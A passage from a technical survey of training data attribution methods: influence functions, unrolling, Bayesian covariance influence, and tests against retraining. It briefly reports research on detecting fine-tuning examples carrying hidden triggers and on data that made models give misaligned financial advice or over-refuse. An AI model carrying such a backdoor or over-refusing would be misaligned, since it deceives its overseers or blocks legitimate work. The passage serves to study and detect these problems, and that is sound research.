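The more serious problem is that removing a whole stage is a very large change for a first-order estimate. Suppose a stage trains a parameter toward the number 1 in ten steps, starting from 0 with learning rate 0.5. The parameter ends at 0.999, so skipping the stage would move it back by 0.999. Unrolling with the exact curvature gives each step a contribution of about 0.001, for a total of 0.01. Each contribution is small because later steps in the stage would make up for the missing one, but skipping the stage removes those later steps too. The estimate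 therefore nearly vanishes when a stage has trained to convergence, however much the stage changed the model.

Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound that is consistent with this. The bound grows with the square of the total size of the removed updates, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. On faces, online comments and chest X-rays, their scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.98 with the results of retraining, but a correlation across test examples would not reveal whether all the estimated effects were too small by the same factor. They say that attribution is most reliable for late stages, and that it is still unknown whether the approach works for pretraining at the scale of large language models.

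## Influence when training is random

Unrolling and metagradients follow one training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the data. Training again on the same data with a new random seed produces a different model. The random starting parameters affect which of the loss's many minima the run reaches. The new seed also shuffles the examples into different batches, so each example appears at a different step and alongside different examples.

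The order of the training examples can affect the result more than whether one of them is included, as the one-parameter model from the previous section shows. Its parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway to each of the numbers 1, 2 and 6, one at a time. The table gives the final parameter for every order, with and without the step towards 2.

| Order | With the 2 | Without the 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
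| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | 3.25 | −0.375 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 3.5 | 3.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 2.625 | 3.25 | +0.625 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 2.25 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 2 | +0.25 |

Removing the 2 can raise the final parameter, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the average change is exactly zero. Someone who trained once with the 2 and once without, using different shuffles, could measure an effect anywhere from −1.625 to +1.5.

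Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in small image classifiers. They treated the effect of removing a training example as a random variable. It is the difference in a query's loss between two models, one drawn from the distribution that training produces with the example and the other from the distribution it produces without it. They sampled each distribution by taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. Their datasets, of 150 handwritten digits and 500 photographs, were small enough to do this for every training image.

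When the starting point varied, the p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. When only the batches varied, they averaged 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting point was the larger source of noise. The average also depended on the model design. On the digits, with varying batches, it was 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network, 0.370 for a three-layer one, and 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network. These averages are more useful for comparing settings than as exact levels of significance. If no image had any effect and the test were accurate, they would all be about 0.5, but the average on the photographs was 0.692 when the starting point varied.

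Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test images whose relationship is stable across runs. Such pairs were rare, though they appeared in most of the experiments. Finding them requires much of the retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid. In the setting they examined most closely, the average scores from influence functions and gradient similarity did not correlate with the average effects measured by retraining.

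That result does not necessarily count against the scores, because the averages they were compared with were also noisy. Suppose a query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs and removing one example shifts its mean by 0.001. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. They argue that even a good method should be expected to agree poorly with single retrainings.

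### Attributing a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of trained models depends on the data. Let $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of an observable $f$ over training runs on the dataset $\mathcal D$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(\mu_{\mathcal D},\, \mu_{\mathcal D\setminus z}\big),$$

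where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. It may be the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other. In the table above, the 2 has no influence on the mean of the final parameter, which is 2.625 either way. But removing it cuts the variance from 0.51 to 0.39, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outcomes is 0.35.

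When Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to synthetic data with a single input, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the mean prediction at a test point only modestly, but made the retrained models' predictions differ far more from one another. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On handwritten digits, the method also identified training images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Such examples affect how reliably training produces a behaviour, but a score for the average effect would miss them.

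The estimates do not require retraining for every example. Researchers can train several models on the full data, shift each by its own estimated response to removing an example, and compare the shifted models with the originals. The spread across models can change because the response differs from model to model.

### Influence functions without convexity

Unrolling can supply these responses, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, they approach influence functions as training continues. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to extra weight on $z$. Averaged over batches, one step of SGD changes it to

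$$r_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta_t H)\,r_t - \eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

In a direction with curvature $h > 0$, training shrinks the existing response $r$ while the gradient $g$ adds to it. These two effects balance when $r = -g/h$, which is the influence function. In flat directions, the response doesn't shrink, so whatever accumulated earlier in training remains.

The theorem makes six assumptions:

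1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded, and neither changes faster than some fixed rate.
2. The learning rates are positive and shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with $\eta_t = 1/t$.
3. The parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
4. At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions of the Hessian.
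5. The non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at these minima all exceed some positive number.
6. From anywhere near the minima, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps converges to them uniformly, and fast enough that the remaining distance, added up over time, is finite.

If the run then converges to a local minimum, the response approaches, with probability one,

$$-H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta) + r_{\text{flat}},$$

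where the pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the non-zero curvatures and ignores the flat directions, and $r_{\text{flat}}$ lies entirely within those directions. If the run instead converges to a saddle point, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

None of the assumptions requires the loss to be convex or to have a single minimum. The influence function describes how a run responds within the minimum it settles in, and scores differ between runs. It omits $r_{\text{flat}}$, the part of the response in the flat directions, which depends on the run's history. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, this part hardly mattered because the query's gradient had almost no component in those directions. The correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training.

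Real training meets these conditions only loosely. A constant learning rate violates the second condition, the proof covers SGD but not Adam, and developers usually stop training language models well before they reach a minimum. The result also covers only the derivative, so using it to estimate the effect of deleting training data entirely still introduces extrapolation errors.

In a second theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace the training run with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as their loss rises. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, shifting each model by its influence function becomes the best first-order way to turn the original distribution into the one that results from down-weighting the example. Sampling from the same kind of distribution before it has concentrated that far leads to a different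 way of computing influence.

### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the distribution

$$p_\epsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-N J(\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)\big)\,\varphi(\theta),$$

where $\varphi$ is a prior, a weighting of the parameters chosen before seeing the data. If the loss is a negative log-probability, $p_0$ is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that describes how plausible each set of parameters is given the data. The total loss appears here instead of the average, so $\epsilon = 1$ adds one full copy of $z$. The expected value of the observable is

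$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f] = \frac{\int f(\theta)\,e^{-NJ(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int e^{-NJ(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating either integral brings down a factor of $-L(z,\theta)$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f]}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\mathbb{E}[fL] + \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

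This is the Bayesian influence function. If parameters that fit $z$ well also tend to give a low loss on the query, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. More weight on $z$ would then lower the query's loss.

The formula needs no inverse Hessian because the distribution already reflects the curvature. Parameters drawn from it vary much more widely in flat directions than in steep ones. Near a well-behaved minimum, the distribution is roughly Gaussian, and its covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian of the total loss. To first order, the covariance of two losses is then the gradient of one, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the other, as in the usual formula.

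Fitting a mean to 1, 2 and 6 shows how Bayesian influence relates to ordinary influence. With a flat prior, the posterior for $\theta$ is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance $\frac{1}{3}$. The Bayesian influence of the 6 on $\theta$ is exactly 1, the same as the ordinary influence for one added copy. For the loss on the query 1, the ordinary formula gives 2 and the Bayesian one gives 1.944. The Bayesian value is slightly lower because an extra example also narrows the posterior, which reduces the expected loss.

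Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters $\theta^s$, which keeps the samples nearby. They draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of SGD with added noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{N\beta}{m}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\nabla L(z',\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t-\theta^s)\Big) + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\eta I).$$

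Here $m$ is the batch size. The gradient pulls the parameters towards low loss, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the trained model, and the noise $\xi_t$ keeps them moving. At each step, one records the model's loss on each of the chosen training examples and queries. After several independent walks, or chains, one computes the covariances from these losses.

The step size $\eta$ and the number of chains and draws determine how accurately the method estimates the covariance. The inverse temperature $\beta$, which controls how strictly the samples must keep the loss low, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ change the covariance itself. Together, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ act as a damping of $\gamma/(N\beta)$ on the Hessian of the average loss. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose them yet. The sampler is also not guaranteed to cover the intended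 distribution when the loss has many flat directions.

The sampling method's scores predicted the results of retraining an image classifier about as well as EK-FAC's did, but they did worse for a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to poor sampling. EK-FAC was about five times faster for the classifier. In a speed test with 400 passages and 18 queries, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models, because it has no matrices to fit. But it must run every passage through the model at every draw. With the 2,000 draws used in that test, ten million passages would take 20 billion forward passes, so the method is better suited to small collections of text than to searching a corpus. It can, however, score every pair of tokens with little extra computation.

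When the distribution is localised, its samples are perturbed copies of one trained model and do not represent the models that other seeds would have produced. Neither example in the covariance has to come from the training data. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the same covariance to judge whether two inputs depend on the same mechanism.

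### How influence changes during training

The covariance is defined at every checkpoint, so researchers can track it through a training run. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that it will change sharply, and sometimes reverse, when a network moves from one way of solving its task to another.

The prediction comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models with flat directions at their minima. The posterior puts the most probability on the region of parameters with the lowest value of $N\bar L + c\log N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\bar L$ is the region's average loss and $c$ measures its complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a $c$ that is 10 higher. The simple solution has more posterior probability until there are about 9,100 examples,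 after which the complex one has more.

Near the switch, the posterior divides between two regions $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. Write $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ for the losses on two examples and $\bar\ell_{i,U}$ for the average of $\ell_i$ within $U$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi_U\mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V\mathrm{Cov}_V + \pi_U\pi_V\,(\bar\ell_{i,U}-\bar\ell_{i,V})(\bar\ell_{j,U}-\bar\ell_{j,V}).$$

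The last term is largest when the two probabilities are equal, so influence may peak in the middle of a transition, especially for pairs of examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions. If the new solution improves one example and worsens the other, this term can also reverse the sign of the influence. The sign may change permanently if the examples are related differently within the two regions. This analysis assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues call the link to SGD the main gap in their theory.

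They first tested the prediction on a network with two linear layers that learned the features of eight objects, among them a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network is known to learn broad distinctions first. It separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The strength $g_k$ of each distinction follows an S-shaped curve,

$$g_k(t) = \frac{s_k\,e^{2s_kt/\tau}}{e^{2s_kt/\tau} - 1 + s_k/g_k(0)},$$

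where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $s_k$ measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for. Distinctions with a larger $s_k$ rise sooner.

Extra weight on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt once it began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog and comparing losses throughout the run gave a similar pattern, as did damped influence functions, so the reversal is not specific to the Bayesian score. The Bayesian scores closely match retraining, but partly because Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that gave the best agreement.

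They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. For the cat, removal did the most harm around epoch 3,000, close to when the dog's estimated influence was most helpful, and the most good around epoch 6,000, close to when that influence was most harmful. The sparrow's critical period came earlier. These comparisons cover the loss only during the removal, so they do not show whether any of the effect lasted.

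Lee and colleagues computed influence between individual tokens in 600 short sequences at successive checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They sorted tokens into classes such as opening and closing delimiters (brackets, for example), parts of words, and tokens that complete a repeated pattern, which induction heads help to predict. Mutual influence between the pattern-completing tokens began to strengthen at step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined, similar to the course that earlier research had found for the induction circuit in Pythia models. Very early in training, giving more weight to either opening or closing delimiters improved predictions of the other class, but it soon began to worsen them.

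These language-model scores are correlations rather than covariances, so they measure how closely two losses move together, not how large an effect to expect. Lee and colleagues also used heavy damping. The settings they tried correspond to values of $\gamma/(N\beta)$ between about 0.5 and 4, and differences in curvature well below these values would hardly affect the scores.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the induction heads forming, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while influence involving the first halves stayed low. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so in this run the rise in influence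 accompanied the heads' formation rather than preceding it.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer of 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and quadrupled the weight of repeated-pattern tokens during a single 500-step window. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000 and their score peaked at about step 9,000. When the window began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the score rose quickly and heads formed as early as step 5,000. A window beginning at step 2,000 made little difference to when heads formed, and earlier windows delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming.

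This is good evidence that the same data can help or hinder a mechanism depending on when the model sees it. However, all the runs used the same starting point and the same order of the data. That isolates the effect of timing in one case, but leaves open how often another seed would give the same result. (A related measure, the susceptibility, applies the covariance to single attention heads.)

A score from the final checkpoint can therefore be zero, or have the opposite sign to the example's score while the model was learning the behaviour. In the network that learned eight objects, the formula for influence on a query's loss includes the query's remaining error as a factor. If training continues until the network fits every object exactly, the dog's influence on each of them falls to zero, however much it shaped the earlier stages. Adding up scores over many checkpoints may not recover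 this history either, because helpful and harmful periods can cancel, as Lee and colleagues point out. To find out when an example mattered, researchers need separate scores from closely spaced checkpoints around the time the behaviour appeared.

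## Whether the scores predict the results of retraining

The methods described so far can give the same example quite different scores. The most direct way to check which is right about the example's effect is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the results with the scores. Researchers do this in three main ways, and a method can pass one test while failing another.

### Test designs

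Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of one example directly, but a new random seed usually changes the result more than removing the example does. Fixing the seed and the order of the batches removes this noise, but the result then applies only to that run. Each retraining tests only one example, so researchers tend to pick examples with extreme scores, and a good correlation among those is weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is accurate. Leave-one-out retraining also can't measure the combined effect of several examples.

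Retraining on random subsets tests many scores at once, and the linear datamodeling score summarises the result. As Ilyas and Engstrom describe it, one draws $n$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_n$ of the same size, trains a model on each and records the observable $f(S_j)$. The attribution method predicts each value by subtracting the scores of the missing examples,

$$\hat f(S_j) = f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{z \notin S_j}\beta_z,$$

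where $\beta_z$ is the estimated effect of including $z$, or $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$ for an influence function. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the $n$ predictions and the $n$ results, usually averaged over many queries.

A rank correlation ignores scale, so a method whose predictions are all a thousand times too small can still score 1. Random seeds also limit how high the score can go. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error into two parts:

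$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The second part comes from the randomness of training, which no score for the data can predict. Suppose the expected loss varies across subsets with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the loss for a given subset varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. A perfect prediction of the expected loss would then correlate at only 0.32 with the results of single runs. Averaging over 50 seeds per subset, as Hong and colleagues did, would raise the correlation to 0.92. Correlations from experiments with different amounts of noise are therefore hard to compare.

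The linear datamodeling score is also a poor measure of whether a method identifies the most influential documents. Suppose one document has an effect of 10 on a query, while 10,000 others have random effects with a standard deviation of 1. In a test on random halves of the data, a method that gives the correct effect for the one document and assigns zero to the rest scores about 0.1. A method that is right about all the others but assigns zero to this one scores above 0.99, even though the first method is better for finding the most influential document.

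In the third design, researchers delete the highest-scoring examples together, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after deleting equally many at random. This is close to what people want from attribution when they clean a dataset, and it also works for internal observables such as the score of an attention head. But it tests only one end of the ranking. A larger effect than random deletion doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because deleting examples found by a crude topic search might have worked as well. The lack of a larger effect doesn't show that the scores are wrong either, since the model may learn the same thing from the remaining data.

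### Early agreement and later doubts

The first results in neural networks looked good. In 2017, Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. The test was fairly easy, because it covered one misclassified digit and the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and each "retraining" continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again.

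Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) made much broader comparisons in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, using datasets that ranged from Iris, a table of flower measurements, to ImageNet's photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deeper ones. For some networks they were good only if training had used weight decay, and their accuracy varied a lot between test examples. Bae and colleagues later traced most of the disagreement to differences between retraining and the local problem the formula solves.

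Schioppa and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, found a limit that remains even without any randomness. Take two runs with the same seed and the same batches that differ only in the weight of one example. In a model with one parameter, the gap $\delta_k$ between the runs changes at each step by roughly

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta c\,\delta_k^2,$$

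where $h$ is the curvature and $c$ is the rate at which the curvature changes. A first-order method keeps only the first term. As the runs drift apart, the part it drops matters more, and the prediction loses its value. Schioppa and colleagues showed this fading in BERT, a language model, and in ResNet image classifiers. They also found that a few steps of further training on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes, so the scores were still useful over a short distance.

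*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they mostly do not. Li and colleagues tested whether the scores could pick out known kinds of fine-tuning example, such as harmful ones or ones containing a hidden trigger. Influence functions did poorly in most settings, and simply comparing the model's internal activations worked better. They attribute the poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the possibility that a change in parameters does not translate into a change in behaviour.

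These results are a good reason not to use influence functions to detect bad data. They are weaker evidence about whether the scores predict the results of retraining, because an example can belong to the harmful category and still have little effect on the model.

### Accuracy along a known training run

MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through one training run, predicts the results of retraining far better than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random subsets of the data and retrained with the same starting point and batch order. With one per cent of the data removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the photographs and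 did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20 per cent of the data, as one would expect of a linear extrapolation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because it tests predictions about one particular run. A method that perfectly predicted the average over many seeds could still do badly. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that repeating MAGIC over several seeds gives the average as well.

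Random removals are also easier to predict than removals of the highest-scoring images, which people usually care about more. One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images. If the effects of single images follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total effect of 500 random images is typically about $22\sigma$, because positive and negative effects mostly cancel. The effects of the 500 images with the highest scores add up to about $1{,}330\sigma$. A linear prediction that is accurate for the smaller change may fail for one sixty times as large.

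In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that track the effect of single examples through the rest of training. They left one example out of one training step, kept everything else the same, and compared the resulting change in a validation loss with the predicted change. They sorted the errors into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and how the model was trained, approximations within the formula, and numerical noise in the computation, which was small.

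The main mismatch was the optimiser. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, but earlier methods of this kind mostly assume plain SGD and so miss an example's effect on AdamW's running averages. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, includes this effect. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

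| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
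| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the largest relative gain, 500 per cent, was from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still close to useless. The learning rate often mattered more than the formula. A small learning rate keeps the model closer to its original path, which makes the first-order estimate more accurate, but the model also learns less in a given number of steps, so there is less to attribute.

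AdamW-influence was also more accurate for examples used near the end of training. It ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when they were used in the last few steps, but errors built up for earlier examples. This makes it harder to trace where a behaviour came from, because the relevant steps may be far back in the run.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, though the gap they measure would also include any error in approximating the curvature. They estimate each score's error from the original run, without retraining. The estimate grows roughly with the square of the predicted displacement. In two small networks, its rank correlation with the true errors was 0.83 to 0.89.

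They also used the scores to choose training data during a run, by predicting each candidate example's effect $K$ steps ahead. On the digits, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error.

These correlations are mostly well below MAGIC's, but the two experiments measured different things. MAGIC predicted the combined effect of hundreds of removals under a training recipe smooth enough for exact derivatives to be useful. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

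### Deleting examples and rewriting them

When fine-tuning language models, deleting the top-ranked examples often has little more effect than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether the scores pick the wrong examples or whether deletion is a poor test of the scores.

They studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They measured it as the average log-probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to score the supervised fine-tuning data, which pairs instructions with responses for the model to learn from, and took 2.5 per cent of the examples from each end of the ranking. Giving more weight to the "helpful" examples should strengthen abstention, and giving more weight to the "harmful"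 ones should weaken it. In one helpful example, the response declines to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. In a harmful one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway.

Luo and colleagues deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. After each change they retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order. Deletion and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training on responses rewritten as refusals.

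| Model | No change | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in all four models, although only slightly for the harmful examples in Gemma3-4B. Some of the gain came from the models refusing too often. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the harmful examples were rewritten.

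A second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, showed a similar contrast. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the unmodified OLMo2-7B scored 0.841, where higher is safer. Deleting either the helpful or the harmful examples gave 0.825, although the attribution scores predicted opposite effects. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply lowered the result to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another benchmark of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples lowered the result almost as far (to 0.346) as rewriting the helpful ones (to 0.334).

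There is a simple reason why rewriting can work where deletion fails. To first order, deleting $z$ changes the observable by $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$, while replacing it with a rewritten version $\tilde z$ changes it by

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(\tilde z) - \mathcal{I}_f(z)}{N}.$$

If the original response has an influence of 1 and the rewritten one has an influence of $-9$, rewriting has ten times the effect of deletion. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with responses rewritten as refusals, the scores rose, and those of the originally harmful examples changed sign. Deletion and rewriting both leave in place the other examples that teach the same behaviour, but rewriting also adds examples that counteract them.

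The examples may therefore be the ones that concern the behaviour even though deletion failed, because their original responses may have taught the model little that it wouldn't have learned elsewhere. The success of rewriting shows that the scores can find instructions where a different response would have a large effect. It doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour, which is what high scores are supposed to indicate.

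In OLMo2-1B, influence scores worked better than TRAK, gradient similarity or a linear probe for selecting instructions to rewrite, at least by the end of training. The comparison did not include a search for similar text, which might have found many of the same instructions.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied broader habits that a model picks up in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on about 25,000 documents and used several attribution methods to decide which to remove. Deleting the top-ranked 10 or 25 per cent generally worked no better than deleting random documents, with refusal as the main exception. Training only on coding problems also brought out many of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the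 base model already had the habits and that almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's responses brings them out, in which case no small set of documents is responsible.

Redundancy doesn't explain every failure. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing all the reckless documents brought this rate to zero. Removing 6,000 documents at random brought it to 13.9 per cent, and removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest brought it to 12.2 per cent. A language model that read and rated each document found nearly all the reckless ones, and removing its selection brought the rate to zero.

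### Redundancy and attribution decay

Removing one training example can have almost no effect even when removing the group it belongs to has a very large effect. Suppose a model trained on $k$ passages that state a fact recalls that fact with probability $1 - 0.5^k$. With ten passages, this probability is 0.999. Removing any one of them lowers it by about 0.001, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.999. The ten separate effects add up to about 0.01, a hundredth of the effect of removing the whole group.

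In *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford measured how the effect of a single source shrinks as the dataset grows. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Retraining one without each training image in turn would take far too much computation, so they built models from which they could remove any training image without retraining. They had developed the approach in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

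Their design is an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. To remove an image, they switch off every component that trained on it. If there are four components and each image is assigned to two, for example, two always remain. The remaining components have never seen the image, so generating again from the same noise shows what the output would have been without it, and nothing needs to be estimated. Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* reports that they checked the method against 1,282 diffusion models trained from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits, and that switching off components gave the same answer as retraining.

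Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to 162,770 images. The more images a model had trained on, the less its output changed when they removed any one of them, a pattern they call attribution decay. The same happened when they removed all of an artist's work. Kaptur reports that removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones from a model's 50,000 training artworks left a generated image essentially unchanged. The decay persisted in models that respond to text prompts.

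In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, the researchers call this the first exact method for efficient deletion at large scale. The result is exact for these ensembles, but an ordinary diffusion model is a single network trained on all the data, and it might retain a particular image more strongly than an ensemble does.

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports that most images from models trained on large datasets can't be traced to the training data, and suggests that this could complicate intellectual property cases. But the experiment measured the effect of removing one image or one artist. If 500 artists painted similar landscapes, removing any one of them from the training data might leave a model's picture unchanged, while removing all 500 might change it greatly.

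Leave-one-out tests also become harder as the dataset grows, because the effect of each example shrinks but the variation between random seeds may not.

### Agreement between methods

When retraining takes too much compute, agreement between several methods can make a result seem trustworthy. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. The first family compares gradients, the second compares the model's internal states, the third uses separate text-embedding models (which turn texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors), and the fourth counts shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and dataset.

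Methods from different families agreed very little. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible and varied little between models. Methods within the same family agreed more, but their rank correlations were often still modest.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 per cent only between word-overlap and embedding methods.

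By this measure, plain gradient similarity predicted the scores of an influence function well, although the average rank correlation between the two was close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. That is hard to reconcile with how the test works. It fits a separate classifier for each query, and the classifier is free to reverse the order, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite ways count as perfectly predictable. Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. An accuracy $a$ for one query therefore implies, apart from ties and sampling error,

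$$|\tau| = 2a - 1,$$

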